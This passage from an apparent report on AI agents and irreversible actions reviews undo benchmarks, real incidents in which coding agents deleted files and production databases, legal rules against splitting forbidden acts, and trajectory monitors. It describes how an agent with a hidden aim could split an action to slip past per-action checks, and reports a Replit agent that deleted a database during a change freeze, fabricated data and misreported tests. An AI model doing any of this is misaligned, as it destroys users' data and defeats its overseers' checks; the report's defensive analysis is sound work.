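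Zhai and colleagues tested the rule in *StreamBench*, a set of three simulated tasks: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. The main experiment had 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. They varied the share of available tools that were read-only or exactly reversible, setting it at 100%, 75%, 50% or 25%. A separate model rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new request | Average quality | Completed steps discarded |
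|---|---|---|
| Return to just before the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the new request | 1.99 | 0 |

Starting again discarded 14.6 times as many steps as the rule did, with no clear difference in quality. The rule's quality score was 3.70 when all tools were read-only or reversible and 2.92 when only a quarter were, which fits the theory.

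Much of the 14.6-fold reduction follows from the design of the test. The new request always contradicted the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and arrived immediately after it, so the rule had only about one step to discard. In separate simulations with a scripted stand-in for the language model, Zhai and colleagues varied when the request arrived. When it came after all the compensable and irreversible actions were complete, the rule discarded 2.10 steps on average and starting again discarded 7.67, less than four times as many.

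The benefit for quality also depended on the model. Keeping finished work helps little if the agent can't build a consistent plan around it. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule still discarded only about one step, but its score of 2.07 was no better than the 2.08 for ignoring the new request and was below the 2.48 for starting again.

Zhai and colleagues also simulated the tools and labelled each one's reversibility in advance. Their experiment could therefore test how to choose a point to return to, but not whether the labels were right or whether the undo would work on a live service. In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) also assume that undoing works, in a simpler setting. They trained a program to cross a grid beside a cliff and let it take back moves that looked bad, which reduced falls by more than 99.8%. Taking back a move reset the simulation to the previous square,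 so the undo could not fail. The result shows how valuable a perfect undo would be, but not whether an agent has one.

### Errors in steps that change something

If undoing is unreliable, it makes sense to focus on preventing the errors that would need it. To identify those errors, *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined records of agents working on airline and shop tasks and on software repairs. It separated steps that changed something from steps that did not, such as looking up a booking, and estimated how each additional deviation from the correct course affected the odds of completing the task.

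A deviation in a state-changing step reduced the odds of success by up to 92% in the airline tasks and up to 96% in the shop tasks. Deviations in other steps had little or no effect. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an agent with an 80% chance of success has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting these by 92% leaves odds of 0.32 to 1, or a chance of about 24%. Cutting them by 96% leaves a chance of about 14%.

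Results improved when Cuadron and colleagues added checks and reflection before state-changing steps and removed old material from the agent's context. One model's success rate rose by 28% in relative terms on the airline tasks and 11% on the shop tasks. Because they made these changes together, the gains don't show how much the checks contributed.

The finding supports the common practice of reviewing changes more closely than lookups, at least for completing tasks. It doesn't show whether the wrong changes were irreversible or whether the agents could have repaired them in time. It also isn't always obvious which steps change something. In Waghmare and Sufi's review, an AI suggested rating a tool for searching a web page as having no effect, but the tool has an option that writes its output to a file. And a lookup that doesn't damage a booking may still give the agent private information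 that it later discloses.

### Simultaneous changes, outsiders and real losses

In Waghmare and Sufi's trials, the colleague always finished before the undo began, so the trials didn't test what happens when a colleague saves a file just after the guard has checked it and just before the program writes the old version back. The check would pass, and the restoration would still erase the colleague's work. To prevent this, the system has to check and write in one indivisible operation, which a database can often do but a collection of separate services usually can't.

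*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes how a single task may change local files, a database, configuration settings and a web service, each with its own way of keeping old versions, or none. If several agents write to the same systems, cancelling one agent's task must not undo another's work. The paper proposes labelling every change with the identifier of the task that made it, so that a coordinating program can find a task's changes and reverse or compensate for them. This would help separate two agents' edits to different records, but would not by itself determine what to do with a row that one agent has added to another agent's table. The paper also leaves open whether to cancel a whole task or only part of it, and when an agent should repair its work instead of rolling it back.

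The experiments also left out the people whom an agent's actions would affect. Zhai and colleagues treat a corrected email as compensation, but no real person had read the first email and acted on it. *UndoBench* used imitation payment services, and a language model played the customers in Kang and colleagues' tests. Waghmare and Sufi designed their file and database trials so that no outsider could see the changes, and they did not test expired undo windows or revoked permissions. An undo that worked in any of these experiments might therefore fail if attempted a month later, or after a customer had read the wrong price.

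None of the studies measured losses in ordinary use. According to *Always-On Agents*, researchers often describe rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well they work. Database engineers have long had suitable measures, such as how much recent work a recovery loses, how long it takes and how often it succeeds. The survey found no agreed definition of recovery for a continuously running agent.

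## Accidents with deployed agents

Reports of real accidents show how an agent's steps combine in ordinary use, but most come from the people involved, and some are wrong. In the cases below where the steps are known, a single command did the damage, and judging that command correctly would have prevented it. The earlier steps still mattered because they changed what the command did or who could repair the damage.

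### Moving files into a folder that does not exist

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the security firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. According to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which excerpts a Mashable report, he asked the agent to move the files from some earlier coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent ran a command to create the folder and then commands to move the files, but Gupta couldn't find the folder on his desktop. After several failed searches, the agent told him it had lost his data and called this an "unacceptable, irreversible failure".

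The AI Incident Database's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) reproduces a press account of Gupta's explanation. The command to create the folder had failed, but the agent moved the files as if it had worked. When a file is moved to a destination that doesn't exist, Windows renames the file instead. Each file therefore took the name meant for the folder and overwrote the one before it, leaving only the last.

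Moving a file is usually easy to undo, because it changes the file's name or location but not its contents. Moving the file back restores everything if someone knows where it came from and the original move didn't replace another file. If Gupta's explanation is right, the second move had already replaced one.

| Step | Effect | Check by type of action | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the folder | None, because the command fails | Allow | Allow |
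| Move the first file | The file takes the folder's name | Allow | Allow: the agent can rename it |
| Move the second file | It replaces the first file | Allow | Refuse: no copy of the first file remains |
| Move each later file | It replaces the one before | Allow | Refuse |

A tool designer could prevent such overwriting by having the move command refuse to replace an existing file, an option that Linux already offers.

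Whether the series could have destroyed the files depends on how the Windows move command works. In a Hacker News discussion of Gupta's post, which the site frontpage reproduces, several programmers objected that Windows would not have behaved as he described. Their comments and tests give the following rules.

| Situation | Windows `move` | Linux `mv` |
|---|---|---|
| One file, destination missing | Renames the file | Renames the file |
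| One file, another file already has that name | Asks first, except in a batch file | Replaces it without asking |
| Several files in one command, destination missing | Stops with an error | Stops with an error |
| One file, missing destination written with a final slash | Stops with an error | Stops with an error |

Gemini CLI had used a single command with a wildcard, a symbol that stands for every file in the folder. Under these rules, Windows should have stopped with an error and left the files where they were. To overwrite them, the agent would have had to move them one at a time, without a confirmation prompt. One commenter suggested that the agent might run its commands through a batch file, which would remove the prompt but not the error. Another pointed out that if the files had overwritten one another, one file with the folder's name should have remained on the desktop, but the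 agent's listing showed no such file.

Near the end of the discussion, a commenter quotes a later message from Gupta's bug report, in which Gupta apologises for the alarm and says he found the files in the top-level folder of his C: drive. The quotation is second-hand, but it fits the objections better than the original explanation does. If it is accurate, the agent destroyed nothing, and a check should have allowed every move.

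The agent would then have been wrong to call the loss irreversible, though it could not reverse the loss itself. It reported that its security settings kept it from searching outside the project folder, which was now empty. Gupta could search the whole drive and could have found the files in a few clicks.

### 883 photographs with one name

In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports the same kind of overwriting that Gupta described. The user had asked Cursor's agent to rename several hundred photographs on a Mac. The agent wrote a loop that built each new name from part of the old one, which it tried to extract using a feature of the command shell bash. The Mac was running a different shell, zsh, so the extracted part came out empty. Every photograph received the same new name and replaced the one before, leaving only one of about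 883 files.

All the renames were inside one shell command, so a per-action check would have run only once, and it would have allowed the whole loop if it classed renaming as restorable. A correct check would have had to work out all the new names in advance. A batch of renames is reversible if every file gets a different new name, none of the new names is already in use, and somebody keeps a list of the old ones. This batch failed the first condition because it gave all 883 files the same new name.

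A reply on the forum recommends a manual version of this test, in which the agent prints every old and new name before it changes anything. The reply also lists places where the photographs might survive, such as the camera's memory card or a cloud service that keeps older versions. Recovery software might also find some of them, because the Mac may not yet have reused their disk space. That chance shrinks as other programs write to the disk, so the time available to undo the loss isn't fixed. The user had already looked for local snapshots and found none.

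### The database that a state file pointed to

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to set up a second website on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud service that also hosted his course platform. He managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers and databases. Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages, called the state file. The command `terraform apply` creates any resources that are in the project's description but not in the state file, and `terraform destroy` deletes every resource in the state file.

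Grigorev describes what happened next in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and adds details in a Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?* Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he put it in the same Terraform project to save $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the whole platform as missing and planned to build it again. Grigorev expected five or six new resources, but the plan listed about a hundred. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission requests, so it started creating them while he was still taking this in. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.

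Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicate resources and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the old Terraform folder, including its state file, from the other laptop and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He did not notice that the agent had unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the new one. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, which it said would be simpler than deleting the remaining duplicates through AWS. Grigorev reasoned that Terraform could remove the duplicates because it had created them, and he let the command run. It deleted the course platform's servers, its network and a database with two and a half years of students' work.

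No check was active, but it is possible to work out what two kinds of check would have decided.

| Step | Check by type of command | Check of the actual state |
|---|---|---|
| Create resources without the state file | Allow: the agent can delete new resources | Allow, at a small cost |
| Delete the duplicates | Ask: deletion is destructive | Allow: Terraform can create them again |
| Replace the state file | Allow: this edits a file in the project folder | Allow: at worst, the agent loses the list of duplicates |
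| Run `terraform destroy` | Ask: deletion is destructive | Refuse: this deletes the only database and its snapshots |

Replacing the state file was harmless in itself, but it changed what the next command would do. `terraform destroy` would have deleted only duplicates before the replacement, but afterwards it deleted the production system. A label attached to the command can't distinguish the two cases, so this is an example of a check failing because it leaves out part of the state.

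Asking Grigorev for permission might not have helped either, since he saw the proposal before the command ran. In his post, he writes that he didn't stop the agent, but in the interview he says he agreed with it. In both accounts, he judged the command by the state file he believed was in place. A request for approval would have been more likely to stop him if it had listed the resources the command would delete, including the production database. He had asked for such a list earlier, before the agent began deleting duplicates one by one.

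Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The missing state file started the sequence, but by itself it only caused Terraform to create too many resources. Restoring the old file was the right way to correct that mistake, but it also made the destroy command dangerous. A person who checked only whether each step was a sensible response to the previous one could have approved all of them.

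Grigorev didn't panic at first, because AWS took a snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m. and he expected to lose less than a day's data. But deleting the database had also deleted its automated snapshots, which he hadn't known would happen. A check that counted last night's snapshot as a way back would have allowed the command that deleted it. To avoid this, the check has to test whether a way back will still exist after the action, as the chain proof requires.

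### One call, prepared by people

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jeremy Crane (2026) describes a faster accident at his company, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sent a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway, that deleted a storage volume holding the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, which left nobody time to step in. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

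The deletion was irreversible for PocketOS from the start, so the loss did not depend on a series of reversible steps by the agent. A per-action check that accounted for what the volume contained would have blocked it.

The accident depended on how people had set up the systems. According to Crane, the agent used an access token meant for managing web domains, but the token allowed any operation, including deleting storage. He also says that Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, so one deletion removed three months of backups. Both arrangements were easy to change. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, and either company could have stored a copy of the data elsewhere. Checking an agent's actions doesn't cover such choices, because people make them before the agent acts.

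Grigorev's accident had a similar background. He kept the development and production versions of his platform in one Terraform state, so a single command could delete both. He thinks an agent should have no way to reach production, because if one command is blocked, a capable agent may find another way to get the same result. He still decided against separate cloud accounts, which he thought would be too much work for a project he runs alone. Instead, he relies on separate Terraform projects, deletion protection, and backups that Terraform doesn't manage.

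### Who could bring the data back

Grigorev could see in the AWS console that the service had made a snapshot at 2 a.m., but nothing opened when he clicked on it. Around midnight he paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill, and an engineer replied within 40 minutes. AWS still had a snapshot that didn't appear in his account. Its support staff could not restore it, so they passed the case to an internal team. About 24 hours after the deletion, the snapshot appeared in his console, and he rebuilt the database from it, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Until then, he had been planning how to reconstruct the records of the course in progress, and he expected to lose those of the older courses for good.

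PocketOS had a similar outcome. Tom's Hardware first reported the loss of months of customer data, and Railway initially indicated that it could not recover the database or any backups. Days later, Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full. Railway also extended its 48-hour deletion delay to more deletions, giving customers time to undo more of their mistakes.

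In another accident in July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, during a freeze on changes that he had ordered. According to the press account in the AI Incident Database, the agent had also made up data and misreported its tests, but the deleted data was eventually recovered.

| Accident | What the agent could do | What the user could do | What the provider could do |
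|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Search only the project folder | Reportedly find the files elsewhere on the drive | Nothing needed |
| DataTalks.Club | Recreate servers, but not the data | See a record of the snapshot, but not open it | Restore the snapshot in about 24 hours |
| PocketOS | No known way to restore the volume | No usable backup on the volume | Restore the data, apparently in full |

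Whether each loss was reversible therefore depended on who was trying to reverse it. Grigorev could not reverse the deletion alone. With AWS's help he could recover from it, but with difficulty, which is R3 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale. The AWS team that held the snapshot could restore the data.

The eventual recovery of the data doesn't mean a check should have allowed the deletions. When the commands ran, neither Grigorev nor Crane knew that a recoverable copy existed, and neither could have restored it without the provider. A check should count on a provider's help only if the provider has promised to keep a copy for a stated period and restore it within a stated time. Even then, restoring the data doesn't undo the outage. Students could not use the course platform for most of a day, and car rental businesses were without PocketOS's service for longer.

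Users also can't always undo an action that a product appears to let them undo. In a report from mid-2026, *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes a command that was supposed to rewrite files but left them empty. The tool's Undo function did not restore them. The user asks for a saved copy before any batch of edits, which would have made the files recoverable, and for an automatic stop when many files suddenly shrink, which might have limited how many were emptied.

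Grigorev now makes sure that he can restore the data himself. He stores copies of the database where neither Terraform nor the deletion of the database can remove them. Every night, about an hour after AWS makes a backup, a program restores it to a new database and runs a simple query to confirm that the data is readable, though this doesn't check that every record is right. The program then stops the new database but keeps it until the next night's copy is ready.

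He also turned on deletion protection for the database in both Terraform and AWS. Anyone with sufficient access can turn this protection off, so deletion is still possible but takes an extra step. The extra step helps a check that reviews one action at a time, because a request to remove the protection is a sign that something irreversible may follow.

### What accident reports leave out

The Gemini CLI case shows how an error can remain in incident databases after it has been corrected. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* still describes the files as permanently deleted, though it attributes this claim to Gupta. The OECD's automated monitor has its own entry, *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), whose AI-generated summary lists "irreversible data loss" and combines the deletion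 with separate reports of security flaws. All accounts of the deletion seem to come from one witness. Someone counting database entries could therefore count the same accident more than once, and count it as a loss when the files may have been on the drive all along.

Such reports also cannot show how often accidents happen, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed. Ten accidents would be a serious problem in ten thousand tasks but remarkably few in ten billion.

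The reports are also a poor sample of what goes wrong. People write about dramatic losses, and journalists pick up the most dramatic. Accidents that somebody quickly repairs seldom get reported. One example appears only as a comment in the Hacker News discussion of somebody else's accident. A programmer there describes an agent that was supposed to remove an unused function but deleted the whole source file. The agent noticed the mistake and restored the file through version control. It used the wrong command to restore it, but this worked because the programmer had told the agent to save a version after every command. The reports also omit losses that nobody has noticed yet and dangerous commands that a check refused.

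An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Gemini CLI's apology was just as thorough, but it seems to have been wrong about the central fact. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command line works and had used AI to analyse the failure. He later blamed that analysis and the agent's replies for misleading him. Commenters disagreed about whether such questions are worth asking. One argued that a model can help find the failed command because it can reread the record of a task faster than a person can. Another replied that it will produce a plausible story whether or not the story is true. Both can be right, since finding a failed command in a log is a different task from explaining why the agent chose it. The log is better evidence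 than a model's account of what happened, and in Grigorev's case the sequence of commands explains the loss without any theory of the agent's motives.

These accidents are also weak evidence of how agents behave when a check might stop them. Grigorev had switched permission requests off, so his agent had no reason to choose steps that would pass a check. The accidents with the photographs and Gupta's files involved ordinary mistakes about names and folders. None of the reports describes an agent splitting up a forbidden action to get it past a check, but such a report would be unlikely even if agents did this, because a user might see nothing to report when the agent succeeded.

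## Acts split into permitted steps: cases from law and economics

People were causing harm through individually acceptable steps long before AI agents existed. Sometimes nobody planned the result, and sometimes a person deliberately split a forbidden act into permitted steps. The steps can look identical in both cases, but the remedies differ. Lawmakers have decades of experience with these remedies.

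### Small decisions that nobody adds up

In 1966 the American economist Alfred Kahn described a "tyranny of small decisions", in which many small choices, each reasonable, lead to a result that the people making them did not want. His example was the passenger railway serving Ithaca, New York. The trains ran in all weathers, but in good weather travellers preferred to drive, fly or take a bus. The remaining fares did not cover the railway's costs, so the company withdrew the service, and the town lost its only reliable connection in bad weather.

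Suppose 10,000 residents each valued having the train available at $20 a year, and the railway needed another $150,000 a year to keep running. Together, the residents valued the service at $200,000 a year, more than the railway needed. But they paid only for the journeys they took, and nobody asked them to pay to keep the train available. A traveller who drove on a sunny day made no mistake, because one more fare would not have saved the railway.

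A reversibility check on each traveller's choice would have rightly allowed it, since someone who drives today can take the train tomorrow. Only the company's decision to close the line was hard to reverse. A check could have blocked that decision, but the railway would have kept losing money until somebody agreed to pay for it. The town needed to decide whether it wanted to pay for a railway before the travellers' individual choices led to the closure.

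### Handing work to AI one task at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about AI and society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human labour. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, firms would have less reason to pay people, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. They compare such a government with states that live on oil revenue.

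Each decision to hand work to AI may be sensible by itself, and a firm that refuses may lose business to one that accepts. At first, the firm can reverse the decision by hiring people again. But Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, so after some years there may be few qualified people left to hire. Whether one firm can reverse its decision therefore depends on what everybody else has decided.

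Attempts to repair the damage can also move it elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and uses the money to support its citizens, they keep an income but now depend on payments from a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues call the possible loss of human influence "effectively irreversible". They stress that it can happen without any deliberate scheme by AI systems, while each system follows its own instructions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. A monitor that followed only one of those agents might find nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring aggregates, such as AI's share of economic output and the share of major company decisions made by AI.

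In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People form opinions about what is happening to them, organise and start conflicts, and all of this can slow or reverse a trend. Jedlička cites a historian's comparison of technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. Jedlička thinks a slide into catastrophe without serious opposition is unlikely.

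Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, replying that companies which profit from AI can spend the money on influencing politics and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to coordinate. This is a reason opposition might fail, but neither it nor Jedlička's historical comparisons establish how likely that is. The objection does weaken the claim that the drift would continue by default. How much it does so depends on when people resist, because Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes, votes and taxes to lose their effect as means of resistance.

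### Adding up cash over a business day

Deliberate splitting is easier to see in banking. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. If the rule applied to each transaction separately, a customer could avoid a report by depositing $6,000 twice. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) therefore requires banks to treat several transactions as one if they know that the transactions are by or for the same person and add up to more than $10,000 in a business day. Banks total cash paid in and cash paid out separately.

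The current text, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires the bank to include all its domestic branches in the total, so using different branches doesn't avoid a report. Spreading deposits over a weekend doesn't either, because the bank examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, says that deposits at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day. If a customer deposits $4,000 a day on Saturday, Sunday and Monday, the bank counts $12,000 on Monday and files a report.

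The total still has gaps because it covers only the transactions that one bank knows about. The bank must also decide who counts as the same person, which is difficult when one owner has several companies. Under guidance from FinCEN (2012), the Treasury bureau that enforces these rules, one factor is whether one business's account pays the others' expenses. The total also resets every day, so a customer who deposits $9,000 on each of five days pays in $45,000 without triggering a report.

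A separate rule closes this last gap. It bars anyone from causing, or trying to cause, a bank not to file a report "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement. Splitting a sum for this purpose, known as structuring, is an offence even if the money was legally obtained and each deposit would otherwise be lawful. Without this rule, anyone could avoid a report by depositing the money in smaller sums on different days.

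A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 in takings every evening for five days leaves the same record as someone who splits up $45,000 to avoid a report, so a prosecutor has to prove that the deposits were meant to evade the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court also required proof that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, so proving the purpose of evasion is now enough.

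### Treating connected steps as one

US courts go further in tax cases. Under the step transaction doctrine, a court can combine formally separate steps and tax them as the single transaction they amount to. Suppose a tax rule exempts gifts of up to $19,000 a year to any one person. By prior arrangement, a mother gives $19,000 to each of five friends, who each pass the money to her son. Each of the ten gifts is exempt on its own, but a court can treat them together as one gift of $95,000 from the mother to her son.

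Courts have used three tests to decide whether steps belong together:

- *Binding commitment*: when the first step took place, had somebody already committed to the later ones?
- *End result*: did the parties plan the steps from the start as a way to reach the final result?
- *Mutual interdependence*: would one step have been pointless without the others?

The mother's gifts would meet the last two tests, because she planned for her son to receive the money and had no other reason to give it to her friends. The gifts might fail the first test if the friends were free to keep the money. None of the tests sets a fixed period, so waiting a day or a month does not by itself separate the steps, though a long gap can make the connection harder to prove.

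Because the doctrine is flexible, people can't always know in advance how a court will group their steps. Courts also usually apply it after the steps have been taken. That is acceptable for taxes, because the government can collect the money later with interest. But if an agent has deleted both copies of a document, a later ruling that the two deletions were a single act won't restore it.

### Projects too small to assess

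European environmental law is meant to identify combined harm before it occurs. Before approving a project that is likely to have significant environmental effects, EU countries must assess it. For some types of project, Ireland required an assessment only above a certain area. *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), a judgment of the EU's highest court (the CJEU), describes what happened with projects below those thresholds.

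| Activity | Irish threshold | What could escape assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Peat extraction | 50 hectares | Work on Clonfinane Bog began in 1994 below the threshold. When somebody asked in 1996 whether it needed an assessment, it already covered more than 50 hectares. |
| Planting new forest | 70 hectares, including adjacent land planted for the same applicant in the previous three years | Several developers could plant a whole protected area if each stayed within the limit. |
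| Converting land to other uses | 100 hectares | In the Burren, a limestone landscape, a survey found 59 newly cleared sites covering 256 hectares in total, an average of about four each. |

These losses are hard or impossible to reverse. Extracting peat drains a bog and changes what grows there. In the Burren, bulldozers had levelled the limestone. Ireland did not deny that it had never required an assessment for a peat project.

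Ireland replied that the European Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds. The court held that the Commission didn't need to prove this, because the fault lay in the wording of the Irish rules. A country that sets a threshold by size must make sure that people can't avoid it by splitting projects. The court added that ignoring cumulative effects could let all projects of a certain type escape assessment even if their combined effects were significant. This reasoning also applies when projects accumulate without anyone intending it, and nothing in the judgment suggests that the 59 sites in the Burren were parts of a plan.

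The forestry rule shows why counting over a period isn't enough. Ireland already added up each applicant's planting over three years, but it didn't combine the planting of different applicants in the same area. A total for each protected area would have included every developer's planting, but it would also have raised a question of fairness, since the last developer to apply would face an assessment largely because of what others had planted.

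The Commission lost the part of its case about sheep farming in Ireland. It had shown that this farming had grown without restraint, and it argued that overgrazing was eroding the soil. But it had not shown that the farming was a "project" within the meaning of the law, so the duty to assess projects did not apply. A rule about divided projects does not cover gradual change that isn't part of a project.

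### US environmental reviews after 2025

US law has recently moved away from adding up environmental effects. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the effects of major actions before deciding on them, though it does not forbid harmful ones. Earlier regulations also required agencies to consider cumulative impact, defined as the effect of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions (quoted in Council on Environmental Quality, 2005).

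The council withdrew those regulations in an interim rule that took effect in April 2025. It confirmed the decision in January 2026 in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (Council on Environmental Quality, 2026), because it said it lacked the authority to bind other agencies. In May 2025, the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that an agency can limit its study to the project in front of it and leave out separate projects, even foreseeable ones. The council's chairman advises agencies accordingly in *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Scarlett, 2025), but adds that they may study other projects if this would help them decide.

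Several agencies have since changed their procedures. The Interior Department removed its requirement for cumulative analysis in February 2026, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. In June, *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews* (Anchondo and Farah, 2026) reported similar cuts at the federal energy regulator.

Cumulative review has not disappeared. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *One Year After Seven County* (2026) that the Supreme Court did not rule on it specifically. WilmerHale examined dozens of later court decisions and found that agencies won more than 80% of them. Agencies could still lose if they left out obviously adjacent projects or skipped the cumulative analysis. Most of these cases concerned decisions made under the old procedures, though, and WilmerHale expects the risk of losing to decline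 as courts apply the new ones.

The change has critics. Paterson (2026) argues in *After Cumulative Effects* that the Supreme Court now asks which projects an agency has authority over, rather than which effects it can foresee. Farber (2026) considers the law dramatically weaker than it was three years ago in *What's Left of NEPA?*. But the old approach was also difficult to apply, because almost any project adds to the effects of others and an agency has to stop its analysis somewhere. The Supreme Court complained that agencies afraid of lawsuits were writing ever longer reviews.

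NEPA itself still requires a full environmental impact statement to list any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of federal resources that the proposed action would involve. Many agencies must therefore report what one action would irreversibly commit, but they no longer have an express duty to add that to what other actions have already used up.

### What an agent's record would have to show

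These laws contain three responses to harmful combinations of permitted steps, and each would need different information about an AI agent.

| Response | Where it fails | What the agent's record would need |
|---|---|---|
| Add up steps over a period | Steps fall outside the period or appear under another name | The time and size of each loss, in a common unit, and the principal behind each agent and account |
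| Treat steps with a common purpose as one | People dispute the purpose, or there is none | The original request, any plan, and which steps relied on the results of others |
| Forbid splitting that is meant to evade a rule | The same steps can be innocent, and punishment comes after the loss | Evidence of why the agent chose those steps |

Adding up the steps is the easiest approach to automate, but the choice of period matters more for irreversible losses than for cash. A limit of $10,000 a day allows $2.5 million over 250 business days. The government may accept this because it wants to know about unusually large movements of cash, not to limit the yearly total. A lost file or a drained bog is still lost when the next period begins, so a cumulative limit on irreversible loss has to cover the whole task, and all tasks that draw on the same files. It also needs a measure of loss, which is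 harder to define than a dollar total.

Steps may be easier to group by purpose when an agent takes them than when a taxpayer does, because an agent's log often contains the request it was working on. The agent's account of its purpose is weaker evidence, as Gemini CLI's mistaken confession suggests. Links between steps are more reliable. If a log records that an agent made a backup, used it to justify deleting the original and then deleted the backup, a reviewer can treat these steps as one deletion without knowing what the agent intended. But this approach misses drift. If a hundred unrelated tasks each delete a few old files, no common purpose connects them, and a reviewer would see the loss only in a running total.

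Intent is the hardest to establish. An agent's written reasoning can help, but it may be incomplete or misleading. An auditor can also compare the agent's behavior on the same task with and without a limit. If it divides the work only when the limit applies, the limit has probably influenced it, though the reason may be innocent, such as an instruction to keep each request small. Punishment is also less useful than it is with people. A bank customer may fear a fine, but the company that deployed an agent would pay any fine for the agent's actions. A ban on evasion could still help before any loss occurs. The rule on cash reports covers attempts, and a company could likewise suspend an agent on good evidence of an attempt, before the total reaches the limit.

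### Error rates when the agent chooses the steps

Intent also affects how far a company can rely on a check's test results. Suppose a check wrongly allows 0.1% of the irreversible actions in a large, varied test. If an agent makes ordinary mistakes that resemble the test cases, the check will allow about one in every 1,000 irreversible actions the agent proposes. An agent with a hidden aim would instead choose actions that the check wrongly allows, so the share that gets through could be much higher.

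The average says little about those actions. Let μₖ be the share of test cases that belong to kind *k*, and qₖ the share of that kind that the check wrongly allows. The measured error rate is

ε = Σₖ μₖ qₖ.

No term in the sum can be negative, so qₖ can be at most ε/μₖ. If the average error rate is 0.1% and one kind makes up 20% of the test cases, the check wrongly allows at most 0.5% of that kind. But if a kind makes up only 0.1% of the cases, the limit is 100%, so the check could allow every action of that kind. The test doesn't measure the error rate for kinds it left out, so an agent that knew of such a kind could succeed every time.

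This worst case assumes that the agent knows or can find out where the check fails. Without that knowledge, it would have to guess, and its refused attempts would leave a record. Testers can also search for weak points instead of sampling ordinary actions, though the errors they find give only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is.

If the check makes no errors and requires exact reversal, an agent can't cause irreversible harm through its choice of steps, as long as nothing else changes the state. The chain proof holds whatever the agent's motives. If the check tolerates small losses, an agent that plans its steps can make them add up even when the check makes no errors. Ordinary work may use up the tolerance only occasionally, but an agent that wants the total loss can use all of it at every step. The number of harmful steps in past logs would then be a poor guide to how many the check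 would allow. The European court similarly judged Ireland's thresholds by what they permitted rather than by proven abuse.

Developers and outside evaluators test whether current models pursue hidden aims over many steps. Finding no such aims makes deliberate splitting less likely, but it does not show how well a check would work against a model that had them. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently outside it.

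## What watching the whole sequence can catch

A reviewer often can't tell from a log why an agent took a particular step, because an accident and a deliberate plan can leave the same record. A trajectory monitor evaluates each proposed action together with the history of the task, so it can stop the step that would complete an irreversible loss, whatever the reasons for the earlier steps. That history needs to include more than a list of past actions, which may show that an agent deleted a file on Tuesday but not whether anyone can still restore it.

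### A record of what can still be undone

To protect reversibility, a monitor needs to keep a record of every change still in effect, including what someone would need to undo it, who could do so and until when. Waghmare and Sufi recommend specifying similar details for any claim that an action is reversible: the part of the state that changes, the saved information, the recovery action, the principal's authority and the conditions under which the recovery works.

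The monitor can then apply a single rule. It refuses an action if any change in the record, including the one the action itself makes, would afterwards be impossible to undo.

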